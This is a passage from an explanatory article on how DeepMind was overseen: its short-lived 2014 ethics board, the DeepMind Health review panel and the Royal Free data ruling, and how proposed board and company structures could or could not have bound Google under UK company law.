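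Some DeepMind staff resigned over the contracts. Turner left in June 2026 and wrote that an experiment in responsible corporate governance had failed. Two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. According to IBTimes UK, Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI and little ability to see what it was doing. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reported that Google replied to the departing staff that it had dedicated channels for ethical concerns and prohibited retaliation. The employees who objected in 2026 relied on petitions, the press and resignations. None of these reports mentions anyone at DeepMind invoking the terms of the 2014 sale.

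## What became of the ethics and safety board?

The board that Google promised DeepMind in 2014 seems to have met only once, on 14 August 2015 at SpaceX, with Elon Musk as host and Reid Hoffman among those attending. Four months later, Musk and Hoffman were backing a new competitor, OpenAI, which made it hard for DeepMind to keep sharing its plans with them. Until at least January 2017, DeepMind still talked about the board as if it were active, but it never named the members. In April 2021, Hassabis reportedly told staff that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the lab's work.

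### Three years without names

The public learned of the board from a leak. Efrati (2014) first reported it in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, published by The Information on the day Google confirmed the purchase. Senior people at DeepMind later acknowledged that the board existed and cited it as proof that the company was a leader on ethics. They would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had met. By contrast, Lucid.AI, a Texan start-up, had a public ethics board of six people by January 2017.

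The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google about the board several times over three years and got one answer on the record. In January 2016, at a press conference about AlphaGo's first win over a strong human player, Hassabis said, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well." He said the board was internal and its discussions were confidential. He added that its purpose for the time being was mostly to educate its members, and that nothing major had happened that was worth announcing.

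This description was generous if, as Metz and colleagues reported, the board never met again after its first meeting five months earlier. OpenAI had announced its founding in December, with Musk and Hoffman among its backers, and Hassabis may have been hoping to restart the board with new people. When The Guardian asked a year later whether DeepMind stood by his comment, a spokesperson said it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI with experience of ethical questions in other sciences, and that getting everyone up to speed took time. Neither Musk nor Hoffman fits that description, so DeepMind may have been looking for replacements. It did not claim to have found any and declined to give details.

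Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, defended the company's silence. He told The Guardian that the board was meant for long-term issues, so doing it well probably mattered more than doing it quickly. His argument is a fair defence of going slowly, but not of hiding the names. If DeepMind had published them in 2015, anyone who read about OpenAI that December could have seen that two people who had sat in on the board's meeting were funding a competitor.

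### The meeting at SpaceX

Metz and colleagues give the fullest account of the meeting, based on three people familiar with it. The group met in a conference room beside Musk's office, overlooking his rocket factory. Larry Page, Sergey Brin and chairman Eric Schmidt came from Google, which now owned DeepMind. Hoffman also attended, as did Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who studies existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future.

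DeepMind's founders said they were pushing ahead with their work and knew it carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned of an explosion in disinformation and predicted that people who lost their jobs to AI would accuse Google of stealing their livelihoods. He argued that Google would have to share its wealth with them and provide a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought these worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it took away.

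The meeting apparently ended there without a decision. One likely reason is that Suleyman had raised a question no ethics board could settle. Answering whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates requires a forecast for the whole economy, and his proposed remedy would have cost Google a great deal of money. The plan could not proceed without the agreement of Page, Brin and Schmidt.

The participants were also worried about different things. Musk feared that AI would wipe out humanity, and Ord studied such dangers professionally. Suleyman, however, called existential risk "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" in a 2015 talk covered by Business Insider's *Google: The artificial intelligence we're working on won't destroy humanity*. A board whose members disagreed about which dangers it should address would have struggled to agree on rules.

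A less damning explanation is that nobody expected a decision. If the board's first task was to educate its members, as Hassabis said in 2016, an inconclusive discussion was a reasonable way to start, and it became a failure only because the board didn't meet again.

### How the accounts differ

Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), gives the account closest to Musk in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. He calls the group a "safety council" that Page had agreed to create with Musk as a member. He says Page, Hassabis, Schmidt and Hoffman attended with "a few others", who could include Brin, Ord and Suleyman. Metz and colleagues mention DeepMind's founders as a group, without saying whether Legg was there. The lists of attendees are therefore compatible.

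It is harder to tell members from guests. Isaacson describes Musk as a member. Mallaby, in a passage quoted by the *Book review* on LessWrong, says that Musk and Hoffman "had been invited", which might describe members or guests. Metz and colleagues say that the members convened at SpaceX but call Hoffman and Ord attendees. Nobody has published a membership list, so we can at most reconstruct who attended.

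Isaacson and the Times reporters also disagree about dates. Isaacson doesn't date the board meeting, but he implies that Musk's disappointment with it led him to hold dinners on how to counter Google, and then to see President Obama in May 2015. That would put the meeting at least three months before the August date in the Times. They also disagree about the birthday party at which Page called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans over machines, which Isaacson dates to 2013 and the Times reporters to July 2015. The August date for the board meeting deserves more weight, because it is exact and Isaacson may have told events out of order.

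| Account | Main witnesses | What the group was | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metz and colleagues | Three people familiar with the meeting | An ethics board that DeepMind's founders had insisted on | Google's leaders dismissed Suleyman's warnings |
| Isaacson | Mostly Musk | A "safety council" that Page had agreed to | Musk decided that the council was worthless |
| Mallaby, quoted in the *Book review* on LessWrong | Hassabis | A safety board that heard DeepMind's plans | Musk and Hoffman betrayed Hassabis |
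| Olson's *Supremacy*, as Lessonist summarizes it | Named and anonymous | A condition of the sale | Google abandoned the board |
| Musk's testimony in 2026 | Musk, under oath | News reports do not mention the meeting | Page did not care enough about safety |

Each witness blames someone else. The views of Google's leaders are the least represented in these accounts. Metz and colleagues report what Schmidt and Page said in the meeting, but not what either thought of the board afterwards or why it never reconvened. Page might have concluded that the board was a waste of time, because a bitter former bidder for DeepMind sat on it and lectured him about extinction.

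### Why OpenAI made the group unworkable

Its founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. Fortune (2015) reported that Musk, Hoffman and the other founders would spend up to $1 billion on research for non-commercial uses that could be widely shared. OpenAI hired its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, from Google.

Of the three outsiders named by Metz and colleagues, only Ord had no known stake in OpenAI. This mattered because a safety board can judge a laboratory's work only if its members see it before the public does. They need to know what the researchers are building, how well it performs and when it might be ready, all of which a competitor would also want to know. DeepMind could have asked Musk and Hoffman to leave the room whenever it discussed its plans, but then they could not have overseen much.

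Hassabis also lost the prospect of a single leading team, on which his plan for safety depended. According to the LessWrong review, he hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers in one team, sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project. Mallaby calls this the "singleton" scenario. A team that is far ahead can slow down to test a dangerous system without worrying that somebody else will release one first. Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's other main organizer, came to the opposite view over dinner in Palo Alto. Isaacson writes that they thought many competing systems would be safer than a few controlled by big corporations, because they would check one another. It is hard to see how the board could have satisfied both sides.

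Musk's part in OpenAI is a good reason for the first group to have stopped meeting, but it doesn't adequately explain why the board was not rebuilt. Google and DeepMind could have replaced Musk and Hoffman with people who had no interest in starting an AI company, such as a judge, a bioethicist or a retired regulator. The spokesperson's comment in 2017 suggests that DeepMind had such people in mind. By then the founders were also seeking a new legal structure for the whole company, and may have preferred to put their effort into that.

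### Did Musk and Hoffman use what they had heard?

In the passage quoted by the LessWrong review, Mallaby writes that Musk and Hoffman used what they had learned at SpaceX to "double-cross" Hassabis. Mallaby is describing Hassabis's anger, so the accusation may be Hassabis's rather than Mallaby's.

If the SpaceX meeting took place on 14 August, the emails from Musk's lawsuit show that he did not get the idea for an AI laboratory there. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote to Musk about his plan for a laboratory in June 2015, and Musk replied on 24 June, "Agree on all", seven weeks before that date. But if Isaacson's order of events is right and the meeting came before May, Musk could have heard DeepMind's plans first and agreed to Altman's afterwards.

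Musk might still have picked up something useful in August, such as how fast DeepMind was progressing, but nobody has said publicly what the stolen information was. The talk that Metz and colleagues describe was about jobs and disinformation, which would not have helped anyone build a better AI. Musk already knew a good deal about DeepMind from investing in it, and OpenAI's early plans for an open-source nonprofit were not copied from DeepMind, which was secretive and owned by Google.

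The same email supports a different complaint, that Musk hosted DeepMind's safety board after agreeing to help set up a competitor. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he told the others at the meeting. Hassabis would have had good reason to feel deceived even if Musk had learned nothing there. This complaint would also explain why Mallaby stresses that the invitation was made in good faith.

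The case against Hoffman is weaker, because he was one of several funders and the June email, which was between Musk and Altman, does not show when he learned of the plan. Suleyman, who gave the main talk at SpaceX, later went into business with Hoffman. He seems unlikely to have chosen a partner he thought had stolen from DeepMind, though this does not replace Hoffman's own account.

Musk's explanation is that Google needed an opponent. He said he had told Page, "if you just hadn't been so cavalier about AI safety", there would have been no need for a "countervailing force" (Fortune 2023, quoting Isaacson's biography). He repeated the argument under oath in April 2026, saying he had wanted "some sort of counterpoint" to Google, an open-source nonprofit instead of a closed company run for profit (Gold, Delouya and Maruf 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*).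 His worry about Google predated the SpaceX meeting, since he had warned Hassabis in 2013 against letting Page control AI.

Some of Musk's testimony is too simple. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission* quotes him as saying, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'." If Metz and colleagues are right that this happened at the party in July 2015, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan. If Isaacson is right that it happened in 2013, Musk waited two years to act on the insult and attended a safety meeting with Page in the meantime. Musk also testified that Page refused to speak to him after he recruited Sutskever, whereas Metz and colleagues say the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk's version fits better with both men being at SpaceX in August.

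Another, less flattering explanation for OpenAI's founding is that Musk wanted to control AI himself. He had tried to buy DeepMind and, according to the LessWrong review, turned against Hassabis after failing. By November 2015 Altman was proposing that he, Musk and Sutskever form the new laboratory's board, with two outsiders to be added later. OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that Musk left when he could not get full control. He told the court that keeping AI from "killing us all" meant keeping it from people trying to make money from it, but later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, was for-profit (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). Musk may have sincerely feared Google and also believed that he was the right person to stop it.

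The verdict does not help to choose between them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reports that the jury found against Musk on 18 May because he had sued too late.

### Was this the "Ethics Board" in Hodson's article?

Hodson wrote in 2019 that a contract gave an "Ethics Board" control of any AGI DeepMind built, and that all three founders sat on the board. He did not mention SpaceX, Musk or Hoffman. Metz and colleagues described the SpaceX group, as did Isaacson, but none of them mentioned any legal power over AGI.

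The two groups have almost the same name, and both go back to the terms of the sale. Mallaby describes the promised board as including DeepMind's founders and some eminent outsiders, which would fit either group. DeepMind spoke publicly of only one ethics board, apart from the panel for its health work. If there had been two, one of the many people who talked to reporters might well have said so.

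But it would have been odd for Google to give Musk partial control of AGI so soon after he had tried to stop it buying DeepMind. It is also puzzling that Musk, according to Isaacson, dismissed the council as basically bullshit, since a seat on a board with legal control of Google's most powerful technology would have been just what he wanted. Perhaps Musk and Hoffman were guests without votes, or the contract gave its powers to a smaller group, which the people at SpaceX only advised.

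A single body seems slightly more likely. If Hodson's source described its legal power correctly, that power would begin only when DeepMind built AGI, so in 2015 its members would have had nothing to vote on, and Musk could easily have thought it existed only for discussion. If so, the safeguard Hodson reported in 2019 belonged to a board that had not met for more than three years. His source told him that the founders sat on it, and they may have been most of its remaining members. The contract could still have been binding, because a board does not necessarily lose its powers by failing to meet, but someone would have had to appoint new members and call a meeting before the board could use those powers.

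### The executives' board of 2021

In April 2021, Hassabis described to staff an ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, that would review both DeepMind's research and its applications, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted on Slashdot. In May, Google announced plans to double the size of its team studying the ethics of AI and to consolidate that research.

The new board's remit was broader in one respect, because it would review work that DeepMind was already doing, while Hodson's Ethics Board would control only AGI, which did not exist. Senior executives can also stop a project on their own authority, which the people at SpaceX are not known to have been able to do.

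The executives worked for the company whose power the original board was meant to limit. An executive responsible for Google's revenue might judge well whether a product would embarrass the company, but he would have a conflict of interest over whether Google should have the product at all. Tallinn had told The Guardian in 2017 that handing control of powerful AI to the highest bidder was unlikely to lead to a good world. "Mostly" allows for a few members from DeepMind or outside, but Google's executives could presumably outvote them. These accounts contain no report that anyone formally dissolved the 2014 board.

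## Which other bodies reviewed DeepMind's work?

At least three other bodies reviewed DeepMind's work or studied its effects before the 2023 merger: an outside panel for its health projects, a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society, and an internal Institutional Review Committee. The health panel is by far the best documented, because its members could speak freely in public and published two annual reports. But they had no power to stop a project or prevent Google's takeover of the health team in November 2018.

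### Why did DeepMind Health have outside reviewers?

DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, an NHS hospital trust in London, in July 2015, after some of the trust's clinicians contacted the company. The work led to Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury, which is sudden damage with few early symptoms. Streams used a standard NHS algorithm rather than AI, and displayed the alerts on phones so that staff did not have to keep returning to an office computer to look for results.

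DeepMind founded its health division in February 2016 and announced the Independent Review Panel at the same time, according to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017). The Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel* states that DeepMind recruited the reviewers in June 2016 in response to criticism of how it used patient data. Perhaps DeepMind announced the panel in February and filled it in June. New Scientist published a critical article in April, which may have hurried the appointments but can't have been the original reason for the panel. Julian Huppert, the former MP who chaired the panel, wrote in the Cambridge Trust & Technology Initiative's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that DeepMind had expected criticism because many people disliked the idea of Google getting even more data.

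### What could the panel do?

Suleyman chose the nine members himself. Besides Huppert, they included Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet; Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service; and the investor Eileen Burbidge. Suleyman wrote in the panel's first report that he wanted people who could be angry and critical: "We need people like that, to yell at us." He admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some persuading to let members work without non-disclosure agreements.

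The members elected their own chair, chose their own topics and read DeepMind's hospital contracts without redactions. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to raise the budget. They used some of the money to hire a security firm, First Base, which tested the app and inspected the data centre. It found ten minor weaknesses and one of medium severity.

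This was unusual access for outsiders. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies that handle sensitive data to set up something similar. But the panel could only make recommendations. It mostly examined projects that DeepMind had already started, and DeepMind did not need its consent to start one.

The terms changed in 2018. The members had worked unpaid as a sign of independence, but found the workload made this unsustainable. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), they agreed to an annual fee of £6,157 each and to one-year appointments that DeepMind could renew. They also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, which gave the company time to prepare a reply but did not let it block publication. DeepMind's head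 of Applied AI would have the final say on new members. Suleyman held that role, so he could now decide who replaced the people reviewing his work.

### The Royal Free's patient records

In October and November 2015, the Royal Free sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients, covering five years, so that DeepMind could test Streams. The panel did not yet exist, so it could not have prevented this. The hospital's contract was with Google UK Limited, which probably made it harder for DeepMind to convince people that it kept its distance from Google. DeepMind Technologies signed a replacement contract in November 2016, which the panel considered much better.

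The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Among other shortcomings, the hospital had not adequately told patients it would use their data in a test, according to WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017), which reprints the regulator's announcement. HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) reported at least four breaches.

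The regulator ruled against the hospital because, under data protection law, it treated the Royal Free as the controller, which decides how to use personal data, and DeepMind as the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The hospital promised to establish a proper legal basis for any future processing and to commission an outside audit, according to WiredGov's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019). The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and found in June 2018 that the hospital's use of Streams at the time was lawful but needed some improvements. Three of the recommendations concerned DeepMind Health, according to King's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (2018).

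The panel published its first report in the same week as the regulator's ruling. It had commissioned a legal opinion from Mills & Reeve, another law firm, which also concluded that DeepMind was only a data processor. The firm found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contract or breached patients' confidence. The panel therefore left the data protection question to the Royal Free, whose conduct it had no role in reviewing.

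BBC News' *Google NHS deal rebuked again by DeepMind panel* reported that the panel had agreed the initial deal was "illegal". But in its written report, the panel criticized only the original agreement's lack of clarity. Huppert may have been blunter when he spoke to reporters.

The privacy group medConfidential complained that the report answered none of the obvious questions about the copying of the data. The main report indeed does not explain why testing a kidney app required five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million people. It praises DeepMind for later creating simulated hospital data, which let developers test software without exposing anyone's records. That suggests DeepMind could have avoided at least some of the problem by building the simulation first.

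In its response to the ruling, DeepMind criticised itself more harshly than the panel's lawyers had. It said it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and people's fears about a well-known technology company working in health, and added, "We got that wrong and we need to do better."

### Were the panel's incentives distorted?

Mallaby argues that the panel's incentives were distorted, and Sergey Brin reportedly complained about it. Reviewers whom a company chooses and funds may go easy on it. But these reviewers also had reputations to protect, and the surest way to prove their independence was to criticize DeepMind. They acknowledged the pressure in their first report, writing that they would have failed if people saw them as "uncritical cheerleaders".

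However, the panel does not seem to have gone looking for faults. Its first report lists nine commendations and seven concerns, some of them small. In the second, the panel said that DeepMind Health had become a leader in its field at involving the public. The panel did sometimes raise issues outside the company's control. When it asked DeepMind to consider whether phones might spread infection in hospitals, DeepMind replied that this was a matter for the hospitals.

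Mallaby quotes from what is probably the most hostile chapter of the 2018 report, on DeepMind Health's business model. The panel began the chapter by observing that public opinion had turned strongly against the technology giants, mentioned Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, and asked how DeepMind Health intended to make money. But the panel had seen no sign of a plan to sell patients' data or use it for advertising, and said it did not believe there was a hidden agenda. It wanted DeepMind to explain its business model because people would otherwise suspect a hidden agenda.

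An executive at Alphabet might reasonably have resented this, since the reviewers were criticizing the company over suspicions they thought were unfounded. Still, DeepMind could have dealt with the criticism by publishing an answer. Brin was also not a neutral judge, because he was Alphabet's president and the same chapter encouraged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet.

### Bracken's resignation

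Mike Bracken had left the panel before it published that chapter. According to several people who spoke to Hodson, he quit in December 2017 because he worried that the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give its members the accountability and powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman had reportedly scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had "no recollection" of the incident.

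Non-executive directors vote on a company's board without managing the company, so with enough allies they can reject a plan or replace the chief executive. Suleyman probably could not have given the panel such votes, because DeepMind Health had no statutory board of its own. If he had promised in writing to drop any project the panel opposed, Google's directors could have overruled him. This is an inference from the company's structure, and Hodson does not report why Suleyman reacted as he did.

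Huppert told Hodson that the panel offered "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because its members could speak openly and owed DeepMind no duty of confidentiality. Directors normally have to keep company information confidential, so a director who loses a vote usually can't take the disagreement to the press. A critical public report may therefore threaten a company that depends on public trust more than a director's dissenting vote would.

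But the members' freedom to speak protects the public only if they use it. The panel's 2018 report mentions Bracken just once, as one of three members whom new reviewers would replace, so readers would have assumed this was ordinary turnover. They learned about his reported objections in 2019, from Hodson's anonymous sources.

### Google takes over the health team

DeepMind acted on much of the panel's advice. DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers Annual Report 2017 DMH Response* (2017) replied to the first report point by point and set out the changes the company was making. By the following summer, DeepMind had published contracts with two more hospital trusts, expanded its work with patients, and replaced an ambiguous yes-or-no button in the app. But it had not clearly explained its relationship with Google. The panel had asked for an explanation in 2017 and said a year later that it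 was still conspicuously absent.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel asked in June 2018 whether Alphabet could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could undo. It recommended finding ways for public commitments, even those not legally binding, to survive a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) welcomed the reviewers' "robust challenges".

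On 13 November 2018, five months after the report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) called the move a major milestone and said that the chance to use Google's scale was one reason for the 2014 sale. DeepMind had given its partner hospitals only three days' notice, according to documents Hodson cited from Freedom of Information requests.

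Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind told Hodson that the hospitals' contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and that Streams becoming a Google service would not in itself allow Google to use the data for its other products. This promise was narrower than Suleyman's, because once Streams belonged to Google, its patients' data would be associated with a Google service.

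The panel had noticed a similar problem in June. DeepMind Health promised on its website never to connect patient data to Google's services, but its breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The panel thought the cloud was secure and wanted DeepMind to explain in plain language what it was promising.

The transfer showed that DeepMind's voluntary promises about its distance from Google depended on Google's willingness to respect them. None of this shows that Google misused anyone's medical records. The contracts the panel had read clearly limited how DeepMind could use the data, and data protection law applied to Google too.

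Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relays an April 2019 Wall Street Journal report that panel members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. The complaint about access is surprising because the panel had described its access as "almost unfettered" in 2017. Access may have got worse, or the members may have disagreed about it all along.

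Earlier that month, Google had abandoned another outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was supposed to advise on AI across the company. Some of the people Google chose for it were controversial, and Schuett, Reuel and Carlier report in *How to design an AI ethics board* that Google shut it down a week after announcing it. DeepMind's panel lasted much longer and lost its role because Google took over the division it reviewed.

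### Ethics & Society and the Institutional Review Committee

DeepMind launched DeepMind Ethics & Society in October 2017, three months after the ruling on the Royal Free. Verity Harding and Sean Legassick led the unit, and outside fellows, including Nick Bostrom, advised it. It studied subjects such as fairness, privacy and the effect of AI on jobs.

Ethics & Society was a research team, not an oversight body. Its staff could publish papers on the dangers of biased algorithms, but they are not known to have had any authority over whether DeepMind built or released such algorithms. Such research may slowly influence a company by changing what its engineers worry about, though it would not have settled a dispute with Google over a particular system.

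The Institutional Review Committee was more closely involved in DeepMind's decisions, but much less is known about it. Schuett and colleagues write, in a single sentence, that it oversaw DeepMind's human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold. They do not say who sat on it or what it decided.

DeepMind published AlphaFold's code in July 2021 and put its predictions in a free public database. This was a sensible point for a review, because a company cannot take back code that other people have downloaded, and research tools in biology can have harmful uses. Schuett and colleagues suggest that ethics boards could assess the risks of a release themselves, check someone else's assessment, or commission one from outside. It isn't clear which of these the committee did, and we can't tell from the wide release whether its review was careful.

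AlphaFold was also a fairly easy test of the committee's independence, because giving the predictions away brought DeepMind scientific prestige and did not require Google to abandon a profitable product. A better test would have been a system that Google was eager to sell and the committee thought too dangerous, but there is no public account of such a case.

An internal committee can review confidential research before anyone outside the company hears of it, which is hard to arrange for outsiders who are free to talk to the press. But its members work for the company and may find it hard to say no to their managers. DeepMind could have combined the two approaches by giving outsiders early access, the right to delay a release, and permission to publish their reasons afterwards. None of the bodies below is known to have had all three powers.

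| Body | Who appointed it | What it could see | Could it publish? | Could it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Review Panel | Suleyman; under the 2018 terms, DeepMind had the final say on new members | DeepMind Health's contracts, software and data centre | Yes, and members could speak to the press | No |
| DeepMind Ethics & Society | DeepMind | Unclear | Yes, as research | No known power to do so |
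| Institutional Review Committee | Presumably DeepMind | Unclear, but it took part in the AlphaFold release | No known reports | Unclear |
| Google's external council | Google | Closed after a week | Closed after a week | Closed after a week |

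## What structures did DeepMind propose, and could they have bound Google?

DeepMind's leaders proposed a separate Alphabet company with independent members on its board, and a "global interest company" with no shareholders. Google proposed instead to keep the Applied division and let only the research side go. Under UK law, the board with independent members could not by itself have bound Google, because a sole shareholder can dismiss directors and rewrite a company's articles of association. The company without shareholders could have bound Google, but only if Google had first agreed to create it and give up control of its membership. The drafts are private, so these conclusions are inferred from general law, and an unpublished clause could overturn any of them.

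### Votes on the 3-3-3 board

According to Mallaby, DeepMind would have left Google and become an Alphabet company under a 3-3-3 board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. This would have been a large improvement for the founders, since Google's nominees held every seat on the statutory board at the time. Alphabet would still have owned DeepMind.

Five votes make a majority on a nine-seat board. If DeepMind's three members vote together and Alphabet's three do the same, either side needs two of the three independents to outvote the other. The independents can't pass anything by themselves, and DeepMind and Alphabet can overrule them by agreeing with each other.

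If an independent is absent and the other two disagree, the vote is tied four to four. Under the default articles the chair then has a casting vote, so the side that supplied the chair would win. If the board instead needed six votes to release a powerful system, Alphabet would have to persuade all three independents, and DeepMind could stop the release with the help of one.

Majority voting would amplify a bias among the three independents. Suppose each sides with Alphabet with probability *p*, independently of the others. Alphabet gets at least two of the three with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, so it wins about 65% of the disputed votes if *p* is 60%, and about 90% if *p* is 80%. Control of the board therefore depends mostly on who chooses the independents.

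| Who chooses the independents | Likely result of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | Alphabet wins by six votes to three |
| DeepMind | DeepMind wins by six votes to three |
| Each side picks one and they agree on the third | The third independent decides; if the two sides can't agree on anyone, the board may be tied |
| The sitting independents pick their successors | Uncertain, with the first three appointments mattering most |

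The power to remove independents could be just as useful to Alphabet. If it could dismiss two unfriendly ones and leave their seats empty, the board would shrink from nine members to seven, and Alphabet's three members would need only the remaining independent's vote for a majority. DeepMind's three members might also give way to pressure, since Page had written that he and Brin would set the pay of Alphabet companies' chief executives. If one did, Alphabet would need the votes of only one independent on the full board, instead of two.

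### What a sole shareholder could do

If the nine were to be statutory directors, Alphabet, as sole shareholder, could have dismissed the six it had not chosen. Section 168 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets shareholders remove a director by ordinary resolution, regardless of any agreement between the company and the director. They must give special notice and vote at a meeting where the director may speak. The director can also ask the company to send written objections to shareholders. A dismissed director may be entitled to compensation, but Alphabet could easily have afforded it.

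If the nine were meant to form a separate oversight body, section 168 would not have applied to them, but they could only have given advice unless a contract or the company's articles gave them more power.

Lawyers have found a partial way round section 168. As Mondaq explains, a company can give a director's shares extra votes, perhaps three for every one on an ordinary share, so that the director can defeat a resolution to remove them. The House of Lords upheld such an arrangement in *Bushell v Faith* in 1970. However, Company Law Club's *Director's removal from office* describes this as protection for directors who are also shareholders, which an independent director with no shares would not have had. DeepMind's founders had sold their shares, so Alphabet would have had to issue them new ones.

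Alphabet could also have changed the articles that created the board. A company can "entrench" an article, making it harder to change than by the usual three-quarters vote. According to Myerson's *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association*, the company might require the consent of an outsider or of a particular class of shareholder. DeepMind could have had an article requiring the independents' approval for any change to the 3-3-3 board. But under section 22 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a company's members can still amend an entrenched article if they all agree. As the sole shareholder, Alphabet was the only member, so it could have repealed the article alone.

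DeepMind also could not have made the article permanent. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, companies formed under the Act cannot make an entrenched article unchangeable. DeepMind was formed under the Act in 2010.

The same rule probably limits what the founders could have achieved through the changes DeepMind made to its articles just before the sale. Those changes could have entrenched an ethics board without every investor's consent, because Better Regulation's *Provisions of the Companies Act 2006 coming into force* lists other parts of section 22 but not its requirement for unanimity. But once Google owned all the shares, it could have removed the provision by itself.

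Alphabet could have given one share to an independent trust, with articles requiring the trust's consent to change the board or dismiss an independent director. Alphabet would then no longer have been the only shareholder, and the trust could have blocked either step. *Business Law Review*'s *Entrenching Provisions in the Articles* considers how minority shareholders might combine entrenchment with weighted votes, special rights for a class of shares and shareholders' agreements. Lawyers who wanted the 3-3-3 board to last would probably have used several of these together.

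Alphabet could also have signed a contract with the founders promising not to vote to dismiss the independents. Section 168 overrides an agreement between the company and a director, but English courts have enforced shareholders' promises about how they will vote. The founders could then have asked a court to stop Alphabet from breaking its promise. This may have been the most practical way to make the board's authority binding, provided that the contract also covered indirect ways of removing that authority. Otherwise, Alphabet could have left the board in place and moved the researchers and their projects to another company.

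### The global interest company

Suleyman describes the more ambitious plan in *The Coming Wave*. The global interest company would have been limited by guarantee, with directors to run it and a separate, fully independent board of trustees. Alphabet would have been its main funder and received an exclusive licence to its technology. The Wall Street Journal report excerpted by Slashdot mentions only a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, but a company limited by guarantee fits that description.

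DeepMind's legal protection would have come from the ordinary rules for companies limited by guarantee, because UK law has no "global interest company" category. Section 5 of the *Companies Act 2006* prohibits a company limited by guarantee from having share capital. It has members instead of shareholders, and they promise to pay a fixed sum, often £1, towards its debts if it closes. Members have no shares to sell, so nobody could have bought control of DeepMind in the way Google did in 2014.

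But the members can still dismiss the directors under section 168 and change the articles by special resolution. If Alphabet had been the only member, it would have had almost the same power as a sole shareholder. The government, for example, has rights over Network Rail, a company limited by guarantee that runs most of Britain's railway tracks. Network Rail's articles (2019) define a "Special Member", who is the Secretary of State or a nominee, and a "Special Director" whom that member appoints.

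To have real power over DeepMind, the trustees would probably have needed to make up all, or at least most, of its members. They could then have replaced a chief executive who ignored them, and Google could not have outvoted them. But if Google had filled vacancies among the trustees, it could still have gained control within a few years without breaking any rule.

Some companies limited by guarantee avoid this by making their directors the only members, so that the board chooses its own successors. That would have protected DeepMind from Google, but it would also have protected the board from everyone else. If Hassabis and his allies had dominated the board, a single organisation would still have controlled any AGI that DeepMind built. An independent board of trustees would have better addressed the founders' own objection to control by one corporation.

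DeepMind could also have divided the members into three classes, for Alphabet, the lab and the public interest, each choosing three directors. Russell-Cooke's *Do You Know Your “Class” Rights?* (2010) explains that the 2006 Act extended the protection of class rights to companies limited by guarantee. Under the default rule, reprinted by Better Regulation, changing a class's rights requires the written consent of at least three-quarters of its members, or a special resolution at a separate meeting of the class. In a class of three members, written consent would have to be unanimous. Class rights would therefore have made the 3-3-3 board much more secure than in a company that Alphabet owned outright.

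### Duties, money and the licence

Directors of an ordinary company must promote its success for the benefit of its members. DeepMind's present directors describe their duty similarly in *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*. But if a company's constitution gives it a different purpose, its directors must pursue that purpose. The directors of a global interest company could therefore have rejected a profitable product because they thought it was dangerous, without worrying that they were failing its owners. That would have removed much of the legal doubt Don Harrison raised at the time of the sale, at least on DeepMind's side.

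A public purpose is less useful if nobody outside the company can enforce it. The Charity Commission can intervene in a charity, but a company limited by guarantee is not automatically a charity. DeepMind might have struggled to qualify as one while giving a single corporation an exclusive licence, because a charity must operate for the public benefit.

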